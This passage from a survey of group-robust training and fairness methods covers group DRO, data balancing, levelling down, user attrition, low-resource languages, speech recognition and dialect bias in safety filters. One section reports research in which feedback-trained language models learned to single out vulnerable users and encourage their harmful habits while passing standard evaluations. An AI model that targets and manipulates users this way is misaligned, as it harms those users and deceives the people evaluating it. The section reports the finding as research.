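The paper reports that average accuracy falls by "1-3%" because it compares the last two columns, where both models stopped early. The drops there are 0.6, 2.8 and 1.4 points. Keeping the stopping point fixed isolates the effect of the objective, which is sensible in research. But no developer who cared about average or worst-group accuracy would choose an ordinary model after one pass through Waterbirds, when it gets 6.7% of its worst group right and has a lower average than the converged model. A developer deciding whether to switch would be giving up the converged model, so the larger drops measured against that model are the relevant ones. The early-stopped baseline also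 makes the gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds look like 79 points instead of 26.

Blond men are under 1% of CelebA, so their 47-point gain added only about 0.4 points to the average. The average still fell by 3.0 points, so losses among everyone else, over 99% of the dataset, lowered it by about 3.4 points. A weighted average would favor group DRO here only if each blond man counted more than eight times as much as anyone else. That weight is well above the 3 that justified moving from model P to model Q in the earlier example, and well below the 81 needed to move from Q to R.

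How much average accuracy falls also depends on the type of regularization. With the strong penalty instead of early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 25 points, to 84.6%, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points. A further refinement adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because small groups tend to do worse on new data than on training data. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by another six points, to 90.5%, but lowered the average by about three, from 96.6% to 93.7%.

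All of these averages assume that future images come in the same proportions as the training images. Sagawa and colleagues tested Waterbirds on equal numbers of each bird over land and water, then weighted the results to match the training proportions. Comparing a weighted average with an unweighted one can hide the loss in average accuracy from group DRO. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists average accuracy on Waterbirds as 84.1% for ordinary training and 93.5% for group DRO. The 93.5% matches a figure in the 2019 paper, where ordinary training scores 97.0% on the same measure, so the 2025 table probably compares averages based on different proportions. Its CelebA figures, 95.0% for ordinary training and 92.9% for group DRO, agree with the original finding of a modest loss.

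### Whether balancing the data does as well

Group DRO adjusts the groups' weights throughout training. A developer could instead fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling each group equally often, after a wider search for good settings. Equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Sagawa and colleagues also prove that for convex losses some set of fixed weights yields the same model as group DRO, but such weights may not exist for neural networks.

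The main challenge to group DRO came from Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each combination five times and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. They also added the CivilComments toxicity data.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
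|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Drawing groups equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Cutting groups to equal size means discarding data until each group matches the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, yet the method beat group DRO there and on CivilComments. It also took about an eighth of the time per pass and barely needed regularization. Group DRO's mean is 1.7 points higher because of its results on MultiNLI. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation in MultiNLI is only a mild shortcut, present in a small share of the sentences, so discarding most of the data to remove it does more harm than good.

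The first row weakens the original result at least as much. Ordinary training now reached worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, up from 60.0% and 41.1% in 2019. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy provided much of group DRO's apparent benefit, though it still requires group labels on the held-out data. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. Knowing the groups when choosing settings therefore made about twice as much difference as the seven-point gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

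Later work mostly supports the challenge. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that existing methods help with some kinds of imbalance and not others. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) introduced a method of weighting individual examples, which beat group DRO with fewer group labels. One recent comparison, *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), looks more favorable to special training. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, while methods such as group DRO and balancing averaged between 63% and 95%. But these figures leave out 33 of 200 runs that fell below a minimum accuracy set for their method, which makes the methods look more reliable than they were.

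*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is the most demanding recent test. It used over 10,000 GPU-hours to tune ordinary training and competing methods on seven image datasets. Group DRO changed the worst group's score by between −1.1 and +1.7 points, and lowered it on five of the seven. Six of the datasets divide people by gender, race, age or skin type alone, and on these ordinary training left gaps of seven points or less between groups. None of these groups was like the waterbirds on land, for which a shortcut fails almost completely. Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds may make fairness problems look easier than they are. Groups of language-model users are probably more like the groups in their datasets than those in Waterbirds, so a developer shouldn't expect gains of 26 or 47 points.

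Very small groups are a problem for all these methods. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) limited most of their datasets to 1,000 images, with eight training images and two held-out images in each minority group. With two held-out images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it nearly useless for choosing settings. The method that did best in their study generates altered images for an expert to label, which in effect supplies the missing minority examples.

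A model can also reach high worst-group accuracy while still relying on a shortcut. In *BiasFlow* (2026), a new output layer trained on the internal features of a group DRO network reached only 40.7% accuracy on the worst group. The network's original output layer had learned to discount the shortcut, but the features still contained it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds at test time, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods.

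### Narrowing the gap by making one group worse

Many fairness methods, unlike group DRO, try to make groups' results equal. A developer can achieve this by harming the group that does better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down when it doesn't help the other group.

Suppose a screening system catches 80% of future cancers in one group of patients and 60% in another. A rule requiring equal rates would allow 80%, 70% or 60% in both groups. The software usually uses the equal rate that preserves the most overall accuracy. It reaches that rate by changing the least certain predictions, and because both groups have some of these, it flags more patients in the second group and fewer in the first. It then misses more cancers in the first group, which doesn't help it find any in the second.

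Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. The examples show that such losses happen, but not that the same gains were possible without them. Reporting only the gap between groups, as is usual, would have hidden the losses.

Fairness methods can make image classifiers worse for every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, applied existing methods to CelebA and found that accuracy fell for both men and women. It fell further for the better-served group, so the gap narrowed. Their explanation, which also accounts for group DRO's early failure, is that a network that fits its training data perfectly already has zero error for every group in that data, so a fairness rule enforced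 there has nothing useful to correct. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) likewise found that methods for equalizing error rates did so by worsening results for all groups.

Results differ for tabular data, such as credit records. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 44 tasks and found that disadvantaged groups usually gained while advantaged groups lost. When the researchers applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone, that group kept its gains and the other lost nothing. About one more person in every hundred received a favorable decision. This is only an option where the number of favorable decisions can increase. A lender may be able to make a few more loans, but an employer with one vacancy can't hire two people.

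Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed product. After a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements to make the audience for each one more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the imbalance but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities such as jobs.

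Group DRO's objective doesn't reward any of this, because making results worse for the better-served group never reduces the worst-served group's loss. By Tan and colleagues' count, though, group DRO still left both groups worse off than well-tuned ordinary training did on five of seven datasets. The held-out data used to choose the models had shown this on only two, so a developer might not have noticed before release. RandAugment was the only method that improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. It trains on randomly altered copies of the images and doesn't take groups into account.

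## Users nobody has labelled, and users who leave

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it treats the set of users as fixed. Companies that run speech recognizers or chatbots often have no such labels, because they don't ask people about their dialect or race and may not know which groups to look for. Their users can also leave. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes how a gap in quality can drive a group away, and proposes a way to protect groups that nobody has identified.

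### How a badly served group shrinks

People who get poor results use a product less, so they supply less of the data for its next version. That version fits them worse, and more of them leave. Let $n_g^{(t)}$ be the number of users from group $g$ in month $t$, and $L_g$ the group's average loss. Then

$$n_g^{(t+1)} = n_g^{(t)}\,\nu(L_g) + b_g$$

where $b_g$ is the number of newcomers and $\nu(L_g)$ is the share of existing users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. If the share who stay is constant, the group settles at $b_g/(1-\nu)$ users.

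Suppose 90 majority and 10 minority users join each month, and both groups keep 90% of their users from month to month. The groups settle at 900 and 100 users. If the minority's retention then drops to 70%, that group shrinks to 80 users in the first month, 66 in the second, and eventually about 33. Its share of the users, and so of the data, falls from 10% to 3.6%. If the next model serves the minority so badly that only half stay each month, the group shrinks to 20 users.

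These departures raise the average. Model P in the earlier example gave majority users a satisfaction of 0.90 and minority users 0.30. As the minority's share falls from 10% to 3.6%, mean satisfaction rises from 0.84 to 0.88, although the model serves nobody better.

Starting with equal groups does not prevent this. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half the users want the answer 1 and half want −1. The loss is the squared error, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stay each round. The best average answer is 0, which treats everyone alike. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the best average answer moves towards it, and more of its members stay. With these numbers, a small imbalance grows by about 10% per round until the model serves one group almost perfectly and the other very badly.

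The loop can be even stronger if newcomers resemble existing users. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommender system that began with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. When a user left, the probability that the replacement came from a given group equalled that group's current share of users. The group that began with 504 users ended up with 8.9% of the total.

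There is less evidence from real products. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half of the listeners who mostly played less popular music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Listeners who left had tended to click on items lower in the list of recommendations, which suggests the top ones suited them poorly. But the two kinds of listener may differ in other ways, so the logs don't establish that poor recommendations caused the gap.

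The same researchers proved that in a simplified recommender, the niche group can leave entirely once the majority's share of users passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how easily the system can tell the groups apart. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the niche group left even though the two groups were the same size. When the groups' data differed enough, both stayed regardless of their shares of users.

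Bad treatment doesn't always make people leave, because some have no better option. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) found that minority drivers on an online platform were more likely than others to remain active, and that minority newcomers were no more likely to quit than other newcomers. Those drivers faced discrimination from people rather than a badly fitted model, but the result is still a reason not to use retention to measure how well a group is served.

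### Protecting groups that nobody has identified

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy assumes one thing about the groups, that each makes up at least some minimum share $a$ of the users. Any such group corresponds to a reweighting of the whole dataset. For a group that is exactly a tenth of the data, the reweighting multiplies its members' weights by 10 and sets everyone else's to zero. A model that does well under every reweighting within a certain distance of the original data therefore does well for every group of at least that minimum size, including groups the developer has never thought of.

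They measure distance by the average squared change in the weights, known as the chi-squared divergence, and allow reweightings up to a distance of $r = (1/a - 1)^2$. Checking every reweighting would be impossible, but the worst one has a simple formula:

$$\max_{Q:\; D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\,\le\, r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\tau}\left\{\sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\tau)_+^2\big]} + \tau\right\}$$

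Here $P$ is the original data, $Q$ a reweighted version, $\ell$ the loss on one example and $\tau$ a threshold. The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. (The 2018 paper has $1+2r$ under the first root, which fits a distance defined as half as large. The difference disappears in training if the developer sets $\tau$ by trial and error, as the paper allows.)

Training then ignores every example with a loss below $\tau$ and weights the others in proportion to how far their losses exceed $\tau$, without needing to know which group any example came from. With $\tau = 1$, an example with a loss of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a loss of 3 has four times the weight of one with a loss of 1.5.

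This protection is broader than necessary. For a minimum share of 10%, the formula allows reweightings up to a distance of 81, although a group of exactly that size is at a distance of 9. The worst reweighting may also combine the highest-loss members of several groups, including groups that the model serves well on average, rather than match any real group. The bound is tight only when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

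In a simulated classification task where two groups started equal, ordinary training became unstable, and on most runs accuracy for whichever group became the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds. With the new method, the minority group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

### The text-prediction experiment

To test the method with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built a system that suggests the next word as someone types. The training data were 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. The team made five mixtures of these tweets, with between 10% and 90% in African-American English, and trained two models on each, one with ordinary training and one with the new method. The models were very simple and predicted each word from the one before it.

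They then set 1,000 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. In each task, a worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects, using a virtual keyboard and one system's suggestions. The worker then rated the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect. The researchers used these answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for every possible mixture, and put the estimates into the population equation.

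In the resulting simulation, the new method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for speakers of Standard American English. A moderate improvement in retention can have a large effect on who remains. Under the population equation, a group that keeps 85% of its users each round settles at twice the size of one that keeps 70%.

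The minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, which the researchers had not expected. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. A system's loss on a group's text therefore predicts that group's satisfaction only imperfectly.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the method than it appears from the numbers. The researchers assigned workers a dialect regardless of how they spoke, so they may not have been typing in their own. "Retention" was an intention workers stated after one short task, and nobody left or came back. The satisfaction score came from a question about how happy workers were with the whole job, not with the suggestions.

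### Neglect or noise

A high loss can mean that the model serves someone poorly, but it can also mean that the label is wrong or the example is meaningless. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot tell these cases apart, and they left open whether any method could protect unknown groups without also fitting bad examples.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the problem occurs in practice. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, Hashimoto's method was less accurate than ordinary training both on average and for the worst group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. When the researchers removed the 1,000 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, about a fifth of the data, the method became stable and accurate. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, both problems returned, while ordinary training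 was barely affected.

Their fix is to discard the highest losses before applying the formula. This raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets tested, by between 0.6 and 5.7 points. But the discarded examples may include the people the model serves worst. In some runs on the CelebA photographs, the method dropped the top 1% of losses, and the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no guarantee of converging and can fail even to estimate a simple average.

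Another response is to look for a pattern in the errors. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, trained a second model to predict where the first goes wrong, and gave those parts of the data extra weight. Errors on a neglected group tend to cluster, which makes them easier to locate than random mistakes, but the method can't protect a group that leaves no trace in the data. It did better for the worst-served group than Hashimoto's method on all three datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it did slightly better on two and slightly worse on COMPAS, where the labels are noisy and the other information in the records is a poor guide to race.

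The best-known later method, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), is simpler. It trains an ordinary model briefly, lists the training examples that model got wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. The paper compares it with a close relative of Hashimoto's method, which minimizes the average loss on the worst-fitted fraction of examples. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

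| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-fitted fraction | Just Train Twice | Group DRO, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 96.0% / 75.9% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 82.5% / 64.4% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 82.0% / 68.0% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 92.5% / 60.5% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

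Across the four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 21 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.8. Training without group labels therefore helped the worst group less and lowered average accuracy more, partly because Just Train Twice gives extra weight mostly to examples outside the worst group. Only 19% of the examples it repeated on Waterbirds came from the worst group, and only 2% on MultiNLI.

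Just Train Twice also depends on group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below the ordinary models in the table. The labelled set can be small, since 119 images were enough on Waterbirds, but someone still has to know which groups to label.

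Wrong labels are still a problem for methods that rely on losses, even when those methods are given the groups. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the training labels on Waterbirds, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. Their own method weights each training example by how closely it resembles a small reference set with known group labels and correct class labels, rather than by its loss. With the same share of labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy was 85.3%. The method does not help a group that is missing from the reference set.

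*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) offers a more optimistic view of using losses alone. It argues that wrong labels produce erratic losses during training, while minority examples produce consistently high ones. Its method still performed well with 10–20% of labels wrong, but the test used images unlike the training data, so the result is only indirect evidence about neglected groups.

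The distinction is harder to make with preference data, because a comparison has no correct label to check against. When the reward model predicts a choice wrongly, the user may have clicked carelessly or may have a minority taste. Telling these apart requires repeated judgments or a way to infer groups from many people's choices.

### Harm to users who report being satisfied

All these methods rely on badly served people producing high losses or low scores. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a case where badly served users give high scores instead. They trained language models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users discussed harmful habits with the model as they might with a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging the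 habit.

The trained model learned to recognize those 2% of users from background information about them. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It scored no differently than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved such scores but did little to change the model's behaviour.

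Average scores are a poor way to catch a model that behaves badly with a small group of users. If a model behaves badly with 2% of users and well with the rest, it passes in 98% of conversations, and a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no bad ones. A standard test may not include any of the affected users.

The worst-off rule would miss the harm too if it measured satisfaction by users' ratings. The harmed users give the model high ratings, so neither group DRO nor Hashimoto's formula would give them extra weight. They might also be especially likely to stay, and the population equation would then make them a growing share of the users. Protecting them requires measuring how well people are served without relying on their approval.

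Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they wrote the 2% to be gullible or overdependent, which probably made them easier to identify. But the effect persisted when they changed how the background information described these users. They recommend inspecting suspicious answers from the conversations used in training, where the behaviour is most likely to appear. A second language model could spot the blatant cases, but it often missed subtler manipulation.

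## Speakers of small languages and dialects

A developer can usually tell which language someone is writing in, so missing group labels are less of a problem here than for other neglected groups. Some languages that models handle badly are small only in how much text they have online. Yoruba and Igbo, for example, each have tens of millions of speakers, most of them in Nigeria.

### How large the gap is

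For *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) wrote five new versions of each of 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages, changing names or numbers and sometimes adding an irrelevant sentence. With new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, median accuracy in Twi, a language of Ghana, fell by 13.5 points across five proprietary models and 12.1 points across five open ones. The drops were smaller in English, at 8.8 and 7.7 points, and unusually small in Chinese, at 4.7 and 4.2 points.

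Most of the gap between languages was already there on the original problems. GPT-5 solved 97% of those in English and 47% in Twi. It solved 88% of the altered problems in English and 38% in Twi. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best model tested, solved 93% of the altered problems in English and 69% in Twi.

The next table compares older and newer models on problems with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. The first group of languages is English, Chinese, French and Japanese, and the second is Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi.

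| Older → newer model | Four well-resourced languages | Five African languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.0 Flash | 75.4% → 89.5% | 65.8% → 76.5% | 9.6 → 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 75.9% → 84.4% | 53.1% → 64.5% | 22.8 → 19.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B → Qwen 3.5 27B | 84.6% → 81.5% | 24.4% → 59.8% | 60.2 → 21.7 |

Accuracy in the African languages rose by more than ten points in every pair. The gap with the well-resourced languages narrowed greatly for Qwen and slightly for GPT, but widened for Gemini because the well-resourced languages gained even more. The newer Gemini model would still be the better choice under the worst-off rule, because gaps don't matter under that rule. The researchers turned off extended reasoning or set it to its minimum, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

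An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gave five Claude models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test as percentages of their English scores. The models scored between 92% and 97% in Hindi and between 53% and 80% in Yoruba. Comparing the models only on widely used languages would have shown little difference between them. In another earlier version, the lowest Yoruba figure was 46%. At that level, a model that got 80% of the questions right in English would get about 37% right in Yoruba, while guessing among four options would get 25%. Anthropic now reports results for Claude Fable 5.2 and three other current models on a different test, Global-MMLU, so the older percentages don't show how those models perform.

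### Which causes lie in the objective

Speakers of Twi and English want the same answer to a mathematics problem, so conflicting preferences can't explain this gap. Xu, Uemura and colleagues had another language model classify the errors that DeepSeek V3 made after the numbers changed. By its classification, DeepSeek misunderstood the wording of 1.2% of the problems in English and 62% in Twi. Arithmetic errors don't explain the gap either, because they occurred in 4.0% of the problems in English and 3.2% in Twi.

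*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys why models do badly on rare material. One cause is the training objective, since a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is averaged over all the text. Suppose one word in every thousand is in Yoruba. A change that lowered the loss on Yoruba by 1 and raised it by 0.002 on everything else would raise the average loss, so training would not make it. If Yoruba had three times the weight, the same change would lower the weighted average.

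When a language has little training text, giving that text extra weight makes the model learn more from it but can't supply the words or facts it lacks. The extra weight can also lead the model to memorize the text, as image classifiers memorized the few training images of waterbirds on land.

A third cause is the choice of vocabulary, which developers make before training. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers choose the vocabulary to represent the whole training collection in as few tokens as possible, so common English words become single tokens while words in smaller languages break into many pieces. Badhe and colleagues report that this splitting makes those languages harder to learn. The choice of vocabulary therefore also optimizes an average, and changing the weights later in training doesn't undo it.

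The last cause is preference data. According to the survey, reward models learn from small datasets dominated by common cases. If few raters speak Yoruba, there will be few Yoruba comparisons, and a reward model trained mainly on English will have to extrapolate to score Yoruba answers. The dominance of English is partly a matter of the objective, since a developer could give the existing Yoruba comparisons more weight. But if there are none because of a shortage of raters, the problem is missing data, which reweighting can't fix. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from this stage.

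### Why group DRO failed on speech

*CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) tested worst-group training on speech recognition, with each language as a group. Ordinary group DRO often worsened results because the languages' losses were on different scales.

Their recognizers use the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct transcript. The model predicts an output for each short slice of a recording. The transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities for each slice, summed over all the alignments that produce that transcript. If the model gives the right output a probability of 0.98 at every slice, the loss is about 2 for a recording of 100 slices and 8 for one of 400. The model does equally well on both, but group DRO treats the longer recording as four times worse.

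Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the best-recognized languages. Dividing each loss by the recording's length did not solve the problem. Some languages also have a higher loss that training cannot remove, because of their sounds, writing or recording quality. Group DRO keeps raising the weight of such a language, and for long stretches one language had nearly all the weight.

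CTC-DRO makes two changes. It builds each batch from one language, with about 50 seconds of audio in total, so that every language's loss covers a similar amount of speech. It also slows the growth of weights that are already large:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h/(q_h+\alpha)}}$$

As in group DRO, $q_g$ is a language's weight, $L_g$ its loss and $\eta$ the speed of the update. The new term is $q_g + \alpha$, where a smaller $\alpha$ spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose two languages' losses stay at 3 and 1. Group DRO would eventually give the first language all the weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, CTC-DRO settles at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, where $3/0.9 = 1/0.3$ and neither weight grows relative to the other.

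CTC-DRO therefore no longer follows the worst-off rule exactly. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, each language's weight is proportional to its loss, and training in effect minimizes the sum of squared losses. Languages with high losses get more weight, but the others always get some.

### Error rates, and who paid for the gains

Bartelds and colleagues drew five sets of six languages from a public benchmark, with an hour of training speech for each language, and trained two existing speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on each set. They repeated the experiment with more data on two of the sets, for a total of 14 comparisons. Group DRO raised the average error in all 14 and the worst language's error in seven. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error in all 14 and the average error in 13.

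Each cell below gives the worst language's error rate, followed by the average across the six languages. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters as a percentage of the correct transcript's length, so it can exceed 100%.

| Worst-served language (model) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Nan (MMS) | 60.8% / 23.4% | 86.6% / 30.5% | 56.8% / 22.9% |
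| Cantonese (MMS) | 49.4% / 15.8% | 55.5% / 20.7% | 44.4% / 15.0% |
| Khmer (XLS-R) | 33.2% / 17.0% | 38.0% / 25.1% | 32.2% / 17.7% |
| Japanese (MMS) | 90.0% / 26.0% | 62.2% / 29.2% | 57.5% / 24.3% |
| Japanese (XLS-R) | 114.8% / 29.9% | 92.9% / 36.8% | 71.5% / 23.8% |

Both changes mattered. Removing the smoothing from the MMS model in the Japanese set raised the average error to 97.9%. With 18 languages instead of six, and equal data for each, CTC-DRO still cut the worst language's error by about 9% in relative terms. The comparison with ordinary training somewhat favors the DRO models, because the researchers picked the saved version of each by its error on the worst language. Much of the apparent benefit in image classifiers came from this kind of selection. The selection method can't explain why CTC-DRO beat group DRO, since it was the same for both.

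The averages in the table count every language equally, however many people speak it or use the product. In the Japanese set with MMS, the error for Japanese fell by 32.5 points, but the error for the other five languages rose by an average of 4.4 points. German went from 5.4% to 10.9%, English from 11.1% to 15.4% and Hebrew from 30.2% to 39.2%. If the other users were spread evenly over those five languages, the average across users would improve only if more than about 12% of users spoke Japanese. With XLS-R the increases were much smaller, at 0.9 points for German and 0.4 for English, though Hebrew still rose by 5.4.

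In this case, protecting the worst-served language, Japanese, reduced accuracy for Hebrew, which has far fewer speakers. A developer who wants to help small language communities therefore can't assume that worst-group training will do so. Even after the gains, an error rate of 57.5% left transcripts in some languages close to unusable.

### Dialects and safety filters

Dialects are harder to label than languages. Parts of a product other than the main model can also serve their speakers poorly, such as the safety filter that many image generators apply to each request. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 requests from Standard American English into five other varieties of English, then compared how filters treated the versions.

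NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in Standard American English, 32.4% in African-American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate for Indian English was almost the same as for Standard American English, and its rate for Jamaican English was lower. Unfamiliar spelling did not explain NSFW-T's errors, since random typos that altered the requests by a similar amount changed its false-alarm rate by less than half a point. OpenAI's moderation tool caught fewer harmful requests in Jamaican English (25.4%) than in Standard American English (30.0%). Depending on the filter, dialect speakers can therefore have more of their harmless requests blocked or get less protection from harmful ones.

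Kim and colleagues then retrained the model behind NSFW-T on mixtures with different shares of Standard American English. They compared ordinary training, equal sampling of the groups, and group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Standard American English in the training data | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.2% | – | – |
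| 99.5% | 84.6% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The model trained only on Standard American English still averaged 95.0% accuracy. At 99.5%, equal sampling provided nearly all the improvement. Group DRO added another 0.7 points, which is negligible because single runs varied by about 17 points.

Adding data did far more than either method. The training set had about 4,150 requests, so moving from 100% to 99% meant including roughly 40 in dialect, or eight per variety. With those, ordinary training almost eliminated the gap. Real dialects would probably need more examples, because a language model wrote the dialect requests and may have used the same few markers repeatedly. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, which may have made them unusually easy to tell apart. Even so, a developer who has no dialect examples should probably collect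 some before changing the training objective.

### Fine-tuning and instructing language models

Tests of group DRO on language models rarely use languages as the groups. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians, and the groups were types of communication, such as shared decision-making. Their results are evidence about how group DRO behaves in language models, not about gaps between languages.

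The researchers scored broad and detailed labels separately using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of correct labels it finds. In the largest model (70 billion parameters), standard group DRO raised the two scores by 0.8 and 0.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. In the three smaller models (one to eight billion parameters), it lowered them by an average of 1.9 and 1.6 points. Both scores fell in the three-billion-parameter model even though the groups' average loss improved.

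STaR-DRO, their alternative, tracks each group's loss over many batches, so one bad batch has little effect. It gives extra weight to groups that stay difficult, up to a cap, and never reduces the weight of the others. It raised both scores by 0.3 to 2.2 points for the three larger models. For the smallest, the detailed score rose by 1.2 points and the broad score barely changed. Like CTC-DRO, it worked better than group DRO by limiting how far one group can dominate training.

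A developer can also apply a worst-group rule without retraining the model. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied one to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. GPT-5.4 generated 55 candidate prompts for medical questions and 55 for financial ones, and the researchers reviewed them. Each question came in 24 phrasings, which varied in language (English or Chinese), the user's apparent knowledge and other features. Another model scored the answers for completeness, usefulness and lost detail.

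The method assigns each prompt a probability of being used. It chooses these probabilities to minimize the worst score across all phrasings and measures, while keeping the average within 0.5% of the best average that any single prompt achieved on the development questions. This resembles the floor rule with the roles reversed, since the average has a guaranteed level and the worst-served group gets the best result possible within that limit.

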